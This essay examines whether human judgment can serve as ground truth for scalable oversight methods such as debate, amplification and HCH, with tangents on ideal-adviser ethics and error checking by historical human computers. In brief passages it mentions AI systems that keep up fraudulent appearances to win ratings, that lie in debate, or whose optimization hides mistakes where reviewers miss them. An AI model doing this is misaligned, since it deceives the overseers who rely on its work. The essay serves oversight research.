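# How reliable humans are as the ground truth for scalable oversight

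## What scalable oversight asks of human judges

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge without help. For many tasks no program can score the result, so people rate an answer or pick the better of two, and developers train the system to produce what those people prefer. These human judgments become the ground truth, meaning the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) framed the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, one of the inventors of debate (an oversight method described below), expects that people can usually see whether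 a model's work is good up to some threshold, above which the models themselves will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

Scalable oversight still relies on human judgment. Many of its methods take as their standard what careful humans would conclude given unlimited time and help (idealized judgment), and try to reach the same answer with limited resources. It is unclear whether idealized judgment gives a single answer, and whether that answer is stable.

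### A report too long to check

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI-written research report on a social science question can contain hundreds of claims, and that verifying one claim can take hours. Verifying 300 claims at two hours each would take a specialist about fifteen working weeks.

Even specialists may misjudge claims in their own field. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level experts to check reports on research questions from their own specialties. Among the claims, the researchers hid some whose correct labels they already knew, and four in five of these contained a planted error. Working unaided, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then spent four rounds settling disputes, in which an AI system challenged an existing label and gave its evidence, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of that gain came from the AI systems,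 which grew more capable from round to round. Still, the experts did much better at settling specific disputes than at checking claims unaided, which is roughly what scalable oversight assumes.

### Where the human answer enters

In direct human rating, a judge reads the whole report and scores it or compares it with a rival report. Human time is expensive, so developers can train a second model to predict the ratings and let it do most of the scoring. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) likens direct human rating to the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. For example, a judge can reward a robot's backflip that she could not perform herself. The report is harder to check. A judge with one afternoon will rate what she can see, such as clear prose and plausible citations, so training will favour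 reports that look well supported. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a system that earns high user ratings by keeping up fraudulent appearances.

Amplification, the method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in response, builds the answer to a hard question from answers to easier sub-questions. A person receives the question "Is this report sound?" and need not read the whole document. She asks sub-questions (is the sample representative? does the statistical model suit the data?), copies of the current AI model answer them, and she combines their answers into a verdict. Developers train the model to predict that verdict directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. At first the model answers at random and the person is on her own. It soon learns the questions she can answer unaided. With those answers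 available she can manage slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of her. (The idealized form of this picture is HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH": a person who can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on.)

In amplification, people choose the sub-questions, answer those at the lowest level and combine the answers, so the method relies on human judgment at every level. No outside measure defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues state that the objective is only implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the model. Their experiments did not test the human part, because a hand-written algorithm replaced the person on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

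Debate needs far fewer human answers. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks one winner. Suppose Alice says the report is sound and Bob says it is not. Bob disputes one of its claims, about a survey. Alice defends the claim with several sub-claims, Bob attacks one of those, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check in minutes, such as whether a cited paper contains a certain number. If each step halves the disputed material, nine steps narrow 512 possible checks to one.

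Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They proved that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes finding perfect play in any competitive board game of limited length. But the proof assumes that the judge never makes mistakes, and they consider it an empirical question whether real people are good enough judges.

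*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard that debate is meant to meet. The standard is a hypothetical computation, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and calls a human judge, or a simulation of one, at the end of every path. Running M would take far too much computation, but debate follows only one path and, if it works, returns nearly the same answer. The claim that M's answers are true is a separate hypothesis, which depends on the judges at the ends of the paths being competent. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the argument.

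### The human oracle

Theorists need a formal stand-in for the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, uses a human oracle of the form

H: X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. If H is asked whether a cited paper supports a claim, it might return "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this further by having the oracle return a fixed yes or no. According to the paper, all earlier theory of debate also treats human judgment as a black box, which a protocol can query but not inspect.

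In this notation, H depends only on the question, so it leaves out the order of the questions, the judge's earlier answers, her tiredness, and which judge is on duty. The notation also treats each repetition of a question as an independent draw. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, derives its protocol's probabilities from independent queries to the oracle. But a real judge who remembers her first answer and repeats it ten times has supplied only one independent draw. If H stands for a pool of people, a split of 0.8 to 0.2 could mean that everyone wavers or that a fifth of the pool firmly disagrees. These cases call for different remedies, but the formula is the same for both.

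Human judges' errors can be random or systematic. Suppose three judges check the same 100 claims from the report and each gets 80 right. If their errors are noise, meaning random and independent, they mostly fall on different claims, and a majority vote is wrong on only about 10. Now suppose all three judges are wrong on the same 20 claims because they all mistake a correlation for a causal effect. The majority vote is then wrong on all 20. These errors are systematic, because they run in a consistent direction and repeating the judgment does not remove them. They are also correlated, because different judges make them on the same questions. The judges who share errors even look more reliable, since they agree on all 100 claims, while the judges with random errors are unanimous on only about 52. Huang and colleagues raise this problem with the common practice of using agreement between annotators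 as a proxy for correctness, since agreement does not reveal blind spots that the annotators share.

Systematic errors are often correlated across judges, but not always. A judge who always trusts famous authors makes systematic errors, but two colleagues without this habit can outvote her. Voting can't correct these errors if the whole profession has the habit.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction, since a protocol must sample the same question more times to deal with noise but ask different questions to deal with systematic error. One weaker assumption in that post is that the human judge errs on at most some small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization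 concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a judge's error rate on ordinary questions could be much lower than her error rate on the questions that matter.

### Two tests for idealized judgment

Idealized judgment is well-defined on a question when its definition yields exactly one answer. It could instead yield several answers or none. For example, a judge with unlimited time might keep changing her mind forever, leaving no final answer to approximate. Irving and colleagues worried about a smaller version of this problem, in which each new statement still swings the judge's view at the end of a debate. That would mean the method is not working. They noted that experimenters can measure the effect by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

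Questions that involve values may not have a single correct answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, which requires deciding how to weigh the benefits and which risks to accept. Two careful people could make those decisions differently and reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. Current research mostly sets this problem aside. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that an AI system's outputs have some quality that is knowable in theory, and Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments. Those are reasonable places to start, but both assume that the questions they cover have a single correct answer.

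An answer is stable if it stays the same despite small changes in who judges it, when they judge it, or in starting conditions, such as which piece of evidence they see first, and despite errors in a few of its sub-answers. Testing stability means repeating the judgment with these variations.

Li and colleagues give an example of the last kind. Suppose the report relies on a statistical assumption, and the judge will accept it if most of the 99 published papers on it support it. If 50 papers do, one misjudged paper reverses the verdict, whereas if 66 do, the judge would have to misjudge 17. A judge who misreads one paper in twenty will make about five mistakes, which could easily overturn the first verdict but cannot overturn the second. Li and colleagues conclude that one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step and is as sensitive to individual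 pieces of evidence as the first case. But the margin of 17 protects much better against scattered mistakes than against shared ones. If 17 of the supporting papers used the same faulty questionnaire and the judge did not know it was faulty, the second verdict would also be wrong.

A judgment can be well-defined but unstable, as the verdict based on 50 papers is. The two failures also have different consequences. The debate protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind leaves unstable questions unanswered, which makes it less useful but not less safe. When idealized judgment is not well-defined, no protocol can find the answer, because the definition doesn't determine one.

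### Older records of divided work

People have split large intellectual tasks among fallible workers before. Before electronic computers, teams of people called computers produced mathematical tables by dividing long calculations into small steps. They had to find one another's mistakes. In double computation, two people did the same calculation separately and compared results. In differencing, a checker repeatedly subtracted neighbouring entries in a table, so that an isolated error produced a recognisable pattern in the differences. Crowdsourcing, in which many strangers online each make small judgments such as labelling a picture, raises the same problem of deciding which answers to believe.

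Amplification and debate assume this structure, and Christiano and colleagues compare amplification to organizing a team of people. They think copies of a model are in some ways easier to coordinate, since copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences. But copies also share the same flaws, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists shared weights, data and training among the reasons to expect correlated errors from AI systems.

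The main disanalogy is that people can check arithmetic answers independently. Calculating a logarithm by a different method, for example, will expose a mistake. There is often no such check on whether a research report is sound. A reader of the UK AISI post asked how anyone could measure the oracle's error rate on questions with no source of correct answers to compare against. The reply was that more resources, such as larger and more expert teams with more time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers. That seems right, but it compares human judgments made with fewer resources to human judgments made with more, so it would miss errors common to both. If the older records show that errors often survived checking even in arithmetic, that would be a bad sign for judgments that nobody can check independently, whereas success in arithmetic would be weaker evidence that oversight can work.

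### Human error on the research agenda

UK AISI's cognitive science agenda lists systematic human error as a research problem, with causes that include idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. UK AISI asks whether it would help to weight raters by their confidence, pool several raters or let them discuss a case first, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth the training data lost to slower judging. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a £27 million programme that drew more than 800 applications and supports cognitive science among other fields. Irving and others on the institute's alignment team have since left to found Resolution, a nonprofit research organization.

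UK AISI's alignment team also wants theorems that would turn unstable computations into stable ones for arguments in ordinary language, as such theorems already do in several mathematical settings. Because proofs may not be available, the cognitive science agenda calls for experiments that make small changes to the inputs of oversight protocols with human participants and measure how much the outputs change. According to the agenda, UK AISI knew of no earlier work on this question.

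## How the careful human's answer has been defined

Researchers have defined the careful human's answer in three main ways: as what one person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, as the output of HCH, and as whatever follows from the replies of a human oracle. Nobody can carry out any of these procedures in full. The choice of definition still matters, because the definitions fail on different questions and because, under some of them, a human judge can't be wrong.

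### One person thinking for a very long time

In the simplest definition, the careful human never tires, forgets or dies, and her answer is whatever she eventually concludes. If J(q, T) is her answer to question q after thinking for time T, then idealized judgment on q is the answer that J(q, T) converges to as T grows. She reaches a final answer to a long multiplication within minutes. She might need several months to decide whether a 300-claim research report is sound, checking every claim and rechecking those that seemed to conflict.

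On harder questions, the answer may depend on details the definition leaves out. Someone has to decide what she reads and in what order, whether she has anyone to argue with, and how she stays sane for 10,000 years. Her values would probably change in that time, so the person who answers may have little in common with the person whose judgment the developers wanted.

### HCH

HCH defines the answer using very many people instead of a very long time. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Consulting it is therefore like consulting an endless series of copies of himself. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

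Suppose Hugh has one day to judge the 300-claim report. He could give one claim to each of 300 copies of himself, have each spend two hours on it, and then read their findings. This takes about as much labour as one specialist working for fifteen weeks. But a single reader who catches an author inventing a citation in claim 12 will be suspicious of that author by claim 200, while Hugh's copies will be suspicious only if one of them reports the invention and Hugh sends the others back to look again.

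In the comments on the post, a reader, cousin_it, asked how much Christiano expected from ten levels of people who each think for one day and ask the level below ten questions. That comes to 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a group could roughly go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could pass one another pointers (short references to longer material). He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether hard thinking can be divided into day-long pieces, which the definition of HCH doesn't settle.

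Another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of definitions with two parameters, the human h and the time t each copy has to think. Replacing a physicist with a lawyer, or an hour with a month, could change the answer.

Christiano also defined three versions that developers could actually build:

- HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
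- max-HCHᴬ is the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns by trial and reward) when it maximizes the rating of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

HCHᴾ is very different from P's prediction of HCH. Predicting HCH would require P to predict what an endless tree of people would say, whereas HCHᴾ only requires it to predict what one person says after consulting P itself, and developers can watch a real person do that. However, the person then relies on a machine that makes mistakes, and Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general. He hoped that all three versions would be as capable as the underlying algorithm or market while still reflecting the person's enlightened judgment. But he saw a tension between these goals, because a more guarded person makes the system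 less capable and more likely to reflect her interests.

### Several answers, or none

A third commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion ends. If the real Hugh hands his question to the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh does the same, and no one ever works on the question.

A simple model shows how the definition of HCH can leave the accuracy of its answers undetermined. Suppose Hugh puts a yes-or-no question to a copy of himself, who puts it to another copy, and so on. Let pₙ be the chance that the nth person from the bottom of the chain answers correctly, and let f describe how each person's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the copy below, so that pₙ₊₁ = f(pₙ). In an endless chain, every copy is the same person in the same position, so they must all have the same accuracy p, with p = f(p). Such a value is called a fixed point. The definition of HCH requires p to be a fixed point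 but doesn't specify which one.

If Hugh always repeats what his copy said, then f(p) = p and every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, so the definition allows both an HCH that is always right and one that is always wrong.

If Hugh always contradicts his copy, and the copy says yes with probability p, then Hugh says yes with probability f(p) = 1 − p. A chain of copies that starts at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, so adding more copies never settles the answer. Hugh and his copy are supposed to be identical, but their probabilities match only at p = 0.5, which is a coin toss, and a chain that starts anywhere else never gets closer to it. A definite yes or no is impossible because Hugh and his copy would have to give opposite answers.

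Now suppose Hugh follows his copy with probability w, which is less than 1, and otherwise relies on his own judgment, which is right with probability a. Then

pₙ₊₁ = w·pₙ + (1 − w)·a, which gives pₙ = a + wⁿ·(p₀ − a).

Since wⁿ shrinks towards zero, pₙ converges to a wherever the chain starts, so this HCH has exactly one fixed point. With a = 0.8, w = 0.9 and a bottom person who guesses at random, accuracy is about 0.70 after 10 levels, 0.76 after 20 and 0.80 after 50. But Hugh is right 80% of the time alone, so consulting endless copies in this way doesn't make him more accurate. To help, the copies would have to do something different, such as answer easier sub-questions or give independent answers for Hugh to combine (reliability amplification, which belongs with the discussion of repetition and voting).

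cousin_it raised the same problem about HCH itself, arguing that the process probably has many fixed points and that some might be weird. One example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that same answer. This is the judge who always repeats his copy, in a more sinister form: once every copy gives the universal answer, every copy has a reason to go on giving it. cousin_it also asked whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined, even for a fully specified human, unless the queries are well-founded. If a bad solution exists, he wrote, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right answer by magic.

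Queries are well-founded when every chain of questions ends. A commenter called Vaniver described how Hugh could arrange this. Hugh answers the questions he can and splits those that are too complicated. He also passes down a record of the splits so far, so his copies can notice loops where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. The answers at the bottom then don't depend on any others, and everything above follows from them. The original question therefore has one answer, or one set of probabilities if Hugh doesn't always answer the same way.

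That answer can still be unreliable. Suppose every question splits in two, each person does their own part correctly 99% of the time, and any single mistake makes the final answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, a tree with three rounds of splitting contains 15 people and gives the right answer 86% of the time. With six rounds, it contains 127 people and gives the right answer 28% of the time. Hugh could use some copies to check others, but the definition doesn't require this.

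### The oracle whose answers define correctness

Debate theory treats the human as an oracle and makes fewer assumptions about people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) begins with a model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be correct, and human judgment defines what counts as correct. The oracle, O, answers yes or no, and a very long review is a set of instructions, M, that can call O many times. The right verdict on a contract is whatever M outputs when O supplies the replies. The main theorems show that, under certain assumptions, a debate between two AI systems can establish what would otherwise take "extremely extensive human reflection" with a fixed number of human judgments, however long the review.

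In this theory O cannot be wrong, because its replies are part of the question's definition. When O's replies are random, M must say yes with probability above 2/3 on every contract that counts as correct and below 1/3 on every other. The theorems therefore don't cover reviews that include a contract on which M says yes half the time. In effect, they assume that idealized judgment is well-defined.

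Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also define correctness by human judgment, but they require the output to be stable. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human oracle's replies change. If a review uses 10,000 human judgments and ε is 0.01, then any 100 of them can flip without changing the verdict. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also assumes this robustness. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgment is already error-prone, so an output that depends on a few human answers is "not very meaningful". They suggest that rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, may make a task robust.

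That seems reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that human judgment determines what is correct. If a person's reply defines the right answer, the reply can't be an error. Calling it an error requires some other standard, such as what most people would say or a fact about the contract.

### Tracking a truth or setting the standard

All three definitions allow two readings. On the tracking reading, the report is sound or unsound whatever anyone thinks, and idealized judgment is a good way to find out which. On the constitutive reading, idealized judgment's approval is all there is to the report being sound. Both readings count ordinary slips as mistakes, but they differ on the deepest mistakes because only the tracking reading allows idealized judgment itself to be wrong.

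| Case | Tracking reading | Constitutive reading |
|---|---|---|
| A tired judge misreads a number | An error, because the page has a different number | An error, because she would correct it with more time |
| A whole profession makes an assumption that long reflection would remove | An error if the assumption is false | An error, because idealized judgment rejects it |
| A whole profession makes an assumption that no reflection would remove | Possibly an error, which human judgment alone would never reveal | Correct by definition |
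| Two careful people never agree on which transit design is better | At least one is wrong, if there is a fact about it | The standard gives two answers |

The third case matters most for scalable oversight because, under the constitutive reading, the most persistent shared errors count as correct answers. This makes theorems easier to prove without making the AI system any safer.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, draw the same contrast. They observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. In their own model, a function v labels every statement true or false independently of human judgment. Neither the AI system nor the human can look up v, and the human sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. For example, suppose an organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has no conflicts. If she picks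 one of its J requirements at random and checks it correctly, she will expose a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. "Error" has a plain meaning here because a room is either double-booked or it isn't. But the model achieves this clarity by excluding every statement without a definite truth value.

Most questions in a research report fit the tracking reading. Whether a cited paper contains a certain number or a sample is representative doesn't depend on what reviewers conclude, even if they all get it wrong. The constitutive reading is more plausible for value judgments, such as how much a quiet street is worth compared with a faster bus. Debate theorists probably adopt the constitutive reading mostly for convenience, since it lets them prove things about a protocol without first settling how good people's judgment is.

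### Ideal advisers in ethics

Moral philosophers have argued about the constitutive reading for decades, mostly over what makes something good for a person. Ideal adviser theories define a person's good as whatever a better-informed version of her would advise. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author explain why these theories need an adviser. Someone may want to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water when it holds bleach, so her actual desires are a poor guide. Her fully informed self would avoid the bleach, but she would also have no wish to look up film times because she would already know them, and looking them up may be what the uninformed person should do. The theories therefore define a person's good by what her informed self would want for her uninformed self. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want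 himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without mistakes.

In 1952, Roderick Firth defended a related theory of morality, in which right and wrong depend on how a fully informed and impartial observer would react. Firth's observer is nobody in particular, whereas Railton's adviser is an improved version of the person being advised. HCH is closer to Railton's adviser because it consists of copies of one person.

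Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable". One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so her informed self on Monday may give different advice from her informed self on Tuesday. Choosing one moment looks arbitrary, and combining the advice from different moments requires a rule for trade-offs that the theory doesn't supply. The single long-lived thinker has the same problem whenever J(q, T) doesn't settle.

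Sobel also argued that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. The adviser might therefore live each life in turn, lose her memory after each, and recover all the memories at the end. But a life she suddenly remembers from a different outlook may seem nothing like the life she lived, and the process might drive her insane. HCH somewhat resembles this procedure, because every copy starts fresh and someone has to combine reports from copies who have learned things she hasn't.

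Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the adviser may need emotional capacities the real person lacks, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her article. Someone without empathy might not care what her empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. The adviser would have to be sympathetic to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, but obtuse to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality left from which to prefer either. Norlin replied that Rosati hadn't shown such a being to be impossible, and that her objections apply only when full information means everything there is to know about the options. They may not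 apply to a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing.

These objections matter little for factual oversight, because a judge can decide whether a survey's sample is representative without having lived several lives. They are more serious when AI systems propose plans that would change how people live, since no human judge can adopt the outlook of everyone the plans would affect.

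gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, points to the premise that the adviser must never err. Without it the argument collapses, because an adviser who can make mistakes can also have incomplete information and sometimes contradict herself. That reply works well on the tracking reading. It is harder to use on the constitutive reading, where the adviser's verdict makes something good and there is nothing independent for her to be wrong about.

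David Enoch raised a related question in 2005 about why anyone should idealize the judge at all. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading set the time, any reading would be right and charging the battery would improve nothing. Likewise, giving a judge more time is an obvious improvement if she is tracking a truth, but it needs another justification if her verdict sets the standard. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offered one for theories that base a person's good on her desires. To find someone's favourite ice cream, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them in different orders. These steps give her a more accurate idea of each flavour, and the tester needs no prior view about which one she ought to prefer. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*,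 but Sobel's example does seem to show that idealizing can make sense without an independent right answer. However, it justifies only help that shows the judge more accurately what she is judging.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that no way of idealizing a person is clearly privileged over the others. Two fully informed versions of the same person might end up with different values because they encountered the same books and experiences in a different order. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who read it would approve of having done so, but it is unclear whether her idealization should include reading it. Asking which procedure her idealized self would choose doesn't help either, since many procedures would produce a self who endorses them. Adding more checkers and more time doesn't obviously help, because one could always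 add still more.

### Acceptable answers instead of unique ones

The best defence of idealized judgment is that an oversight scheme may not need a unique answer. If two transit designs are both good, it does little harm if careful people choose differently. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that a theory of well-being can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a sensible definition of "bald" leaves some heads undecided. Carlsmith similarly allows that a person's possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal and still all reject a plan to spend everything on eating bricks. Philosophers also still defend the underlying theories. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) argues that versions based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics maintain.

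crazy88 and the co-author apply this defence to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A theory that says what value is must give a plausible answer in every case. A technique for finding out what someone values only has to be reasonably accurate. Their example is a simulated parliament, in which versions of one person from different times and paths of development vote and trade with one another. They think it avoids at least three of Sobel's four objections. The one that probably remains is that idealized selves, used to a far better existence, might decide that the ordinary person is better off dead. The outcome could also depend on who gets a seat: if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection might produce a vote by the mad.

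Let S(q) be the set of answers to question q that reasonable versions of the idealization produce, and let A(q) be the set of acceptable answers. Uniqueness requires S(q) to contain exactly one answer. The defence requires only that S(q) contain at least one answer and that all its answers be in A(q). This is a much weaker demand, and it's plausible for many practical questions. How often it holds depends partly on whether careful people agree more as they reflect, and there is some evidence from expert judgment that they do.

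But every answer in S(q) has to be acceptable, because a capable AI system under training may find the one that earns it the most reward. The judge who always contradicts his copy fails this test because he leaves S(q) empty. cousin_it's universal answer also fails, because it satisfies the definition of HCH but nobody would accept it. Developers would need a way to exclude such answers, and they can't ask HCH, because an HCH that had settled on the universal answer would approve of it.

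## How human computers checked their work

From the 1760s until electronic computers replaced them, observatories and governments divided very long calculations among people, much as HCH divides a question among imaginary copies of one person. Many of these workers followed written rules without knowing the mathematics behind them. A wrong figure in a navigation table could wreck a ship, so the people who ran these projects worked hard to find mistakes. Each of their methods caught some kinds of mistakes but missed others.

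### Computer, anti-computer and comparer

Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, launched the *Nautical Almanac* with an edition for 1767. It listed predicted positions of the Moon and other celestial bodies, which sailors compared with their own observations to work out their longitude. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades*, the tables cut that calculation from four hours to about 30 minutes. Maskelyne paid human computers by the piece to calculate the tables at home.

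Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* describes how Nevil Maskelyne organized the human computers who calculated tables for the *Nautical Almanac*. Each computer did a whole month of tables at a time. Written "precepts" set out the steps, and printed forms showed which numbers to look up in which of fourteen books. A second person, the anti-computer, calculated the same month, and a comparer checked the two sets of results against each other.

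This double computation catches slips that only one of the two people makes. If the computer copies 17 as 71, the anti-computer probably won't. But a mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong, so someone has to recheck the working. George Wilkins, a later head of the Almanac, writes in Fiala and Dick's *Proceedings, Nautical Almanac Office Sesquicentennial Symposium* (1999) that resolving discrepancies often took a long time. In 1832 a new superintendent, W. S. Stratford, replaced the home workers with a central office.

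Double computation misses errors that both people take from the same source. If a precept was wrong, or one of the fourteen books had a misprint, both would get the same wrong figure and the comparer would pass it. The method also relies on the two people working separately, which was hard to enforce from a distance, and some computers copied from each other. Maskelyne's payroll didn't show who was doing the work. He hired John Edwards in 1773, but Edwards's wife Mary did nearly all the computing. When John died in 1784, she asked to carry on in her own name, and she was soon calculating a full year of tables at a time. After the comparer died in 1809, she briefly compared six months of each almanac as well as computing six.

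The arrangement also needed a good supervisor. After Maskelyne died in 1811, two people still calculated every table and a third still compared their results. Even so, Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) report in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* that the work seems to have suffered. Wilkins blames Maskelyne's successor, John Pond, for failing to keep proper control.

### De Prony's logarithm workshop

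In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to divide the work in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in analysis turned them into numerical instructions. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did millions of additions and subtractions.

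Addition was enough because de Prony used the method of differences. To list the cubes this way, for example, a worker starts with 1, 7, 12 and 6. He adds the second number to the first to get 8, the third to the second to get 19, and the fourth to the third to get 18, and leaves the 6 unchanged. Repeating these additions on the new numbers makes the first number 27, then 64, then 125, and so on through the cubes, without any multiplication. With logarithms, the last number changes slowly instead of staying fixed, so the worker needs new starting numbers from time to time.

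The drawback is that every result depends on the ones before it. If the worker writes 25 instead of 24 in the third column, the next cube, 64, is still right, but the four after it are too large by 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the errors keep growing. De Prony's workers did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, in duplicate to control for errors. Duplication would expose a slip like this one. But if both copies began from the same starting numbers, a mistake in those numbers would have caused the same errors in both.

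De Prony reported that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers with the most limited intelligence, who had "an automatic existence, so to speak". The English mathematician Charles Babbage often repeated the remark, because it suggested that a machine could do the work. Daston gives no error counts to support de Prony's claim, so it may be only a supervisor's impression.

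The Almanac office in the 1930s provides some similar evidence. Donald Sadler joined the office in 1930 with a first-class degree in mathematics from Cambridge and later ran it. In his memoir, *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (Sadler, 2008), he recalls making many errors, both systematic and accidental, in one of his first tables of the Moon. The two brothers who taught him, named Daniels, knew little of the theory, but they applied their instructions rigorously and rarely made an arithmetical mistake. Knowing the procedure well seems to have mattered more than understanding why it worked. Daston argues, however, that computers who let calculation become automatic risked making more errors.

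### Differencing

A checker can test a finished table by running de Prony's method backwards. The checker subtracts each entry from the next, then does the same to the resulting differences, and so on. For the cubes, the fourth differences are all zero. The right-hand column below shows what happens when 125 is wrongly entered as 126.

| | Correct table | Table with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes of 1 to 9 | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512, 729 | 1, 8, 27, 64, **126**, 216, 343, 512, 729 |
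| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169, 217 | 7, 19, 37, 62, 90, 127, 169, 217 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 | 12, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 48 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 3, 9, 5, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 |

An error of size e in one entry adds e, −4e, 6e, −4e, e to the fourth differences. The largest of these lines up with the faulty entry, and dividing it by 6 gives the size of the error. If someone swapped two digits and wrote 334 for 343, the largest fourth difference would be −54, so the entry must be 9 too small. Unlike double computation, differencing shows which figure is wrong and what it should be without anyone repeating the original calculation.

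A subtraction mistake made during checking produces a different pattern from an error in the table. An error of 1 in a first difference adds 1, −3, 3, −1 to the fourth differences, so a careful checker can tell the two apart.

The check relies on the table's entries lying on a smooth curve when plotted. The Moon's position at midnight changes smoothly from day to day, so an isolated error stands out. A list of unrelated numbers, such as the populations of towns in alphabetical order, has no expected pattern, so differencing would not reveal errors in it.

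Rounding also limits the method. Each table entry can be off by up to half a unit in the last place, and rounding alone can push a fourth difference as high as 8 or as low as −8. An error of 1 unit changes a fourth difference by at most 6, which rounding can mask, but an error of 10 units changes one by as much as 60 and is obvious. Leslie Comrie, the New Zealand astronomer who ran the Almanac office from 1930 to 1936, accepted this limit. Sadler recalls that Comrie allowed errors of 1, or possibly 2, in the last figure of the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, and used differencing to keep errors from exceeding that.

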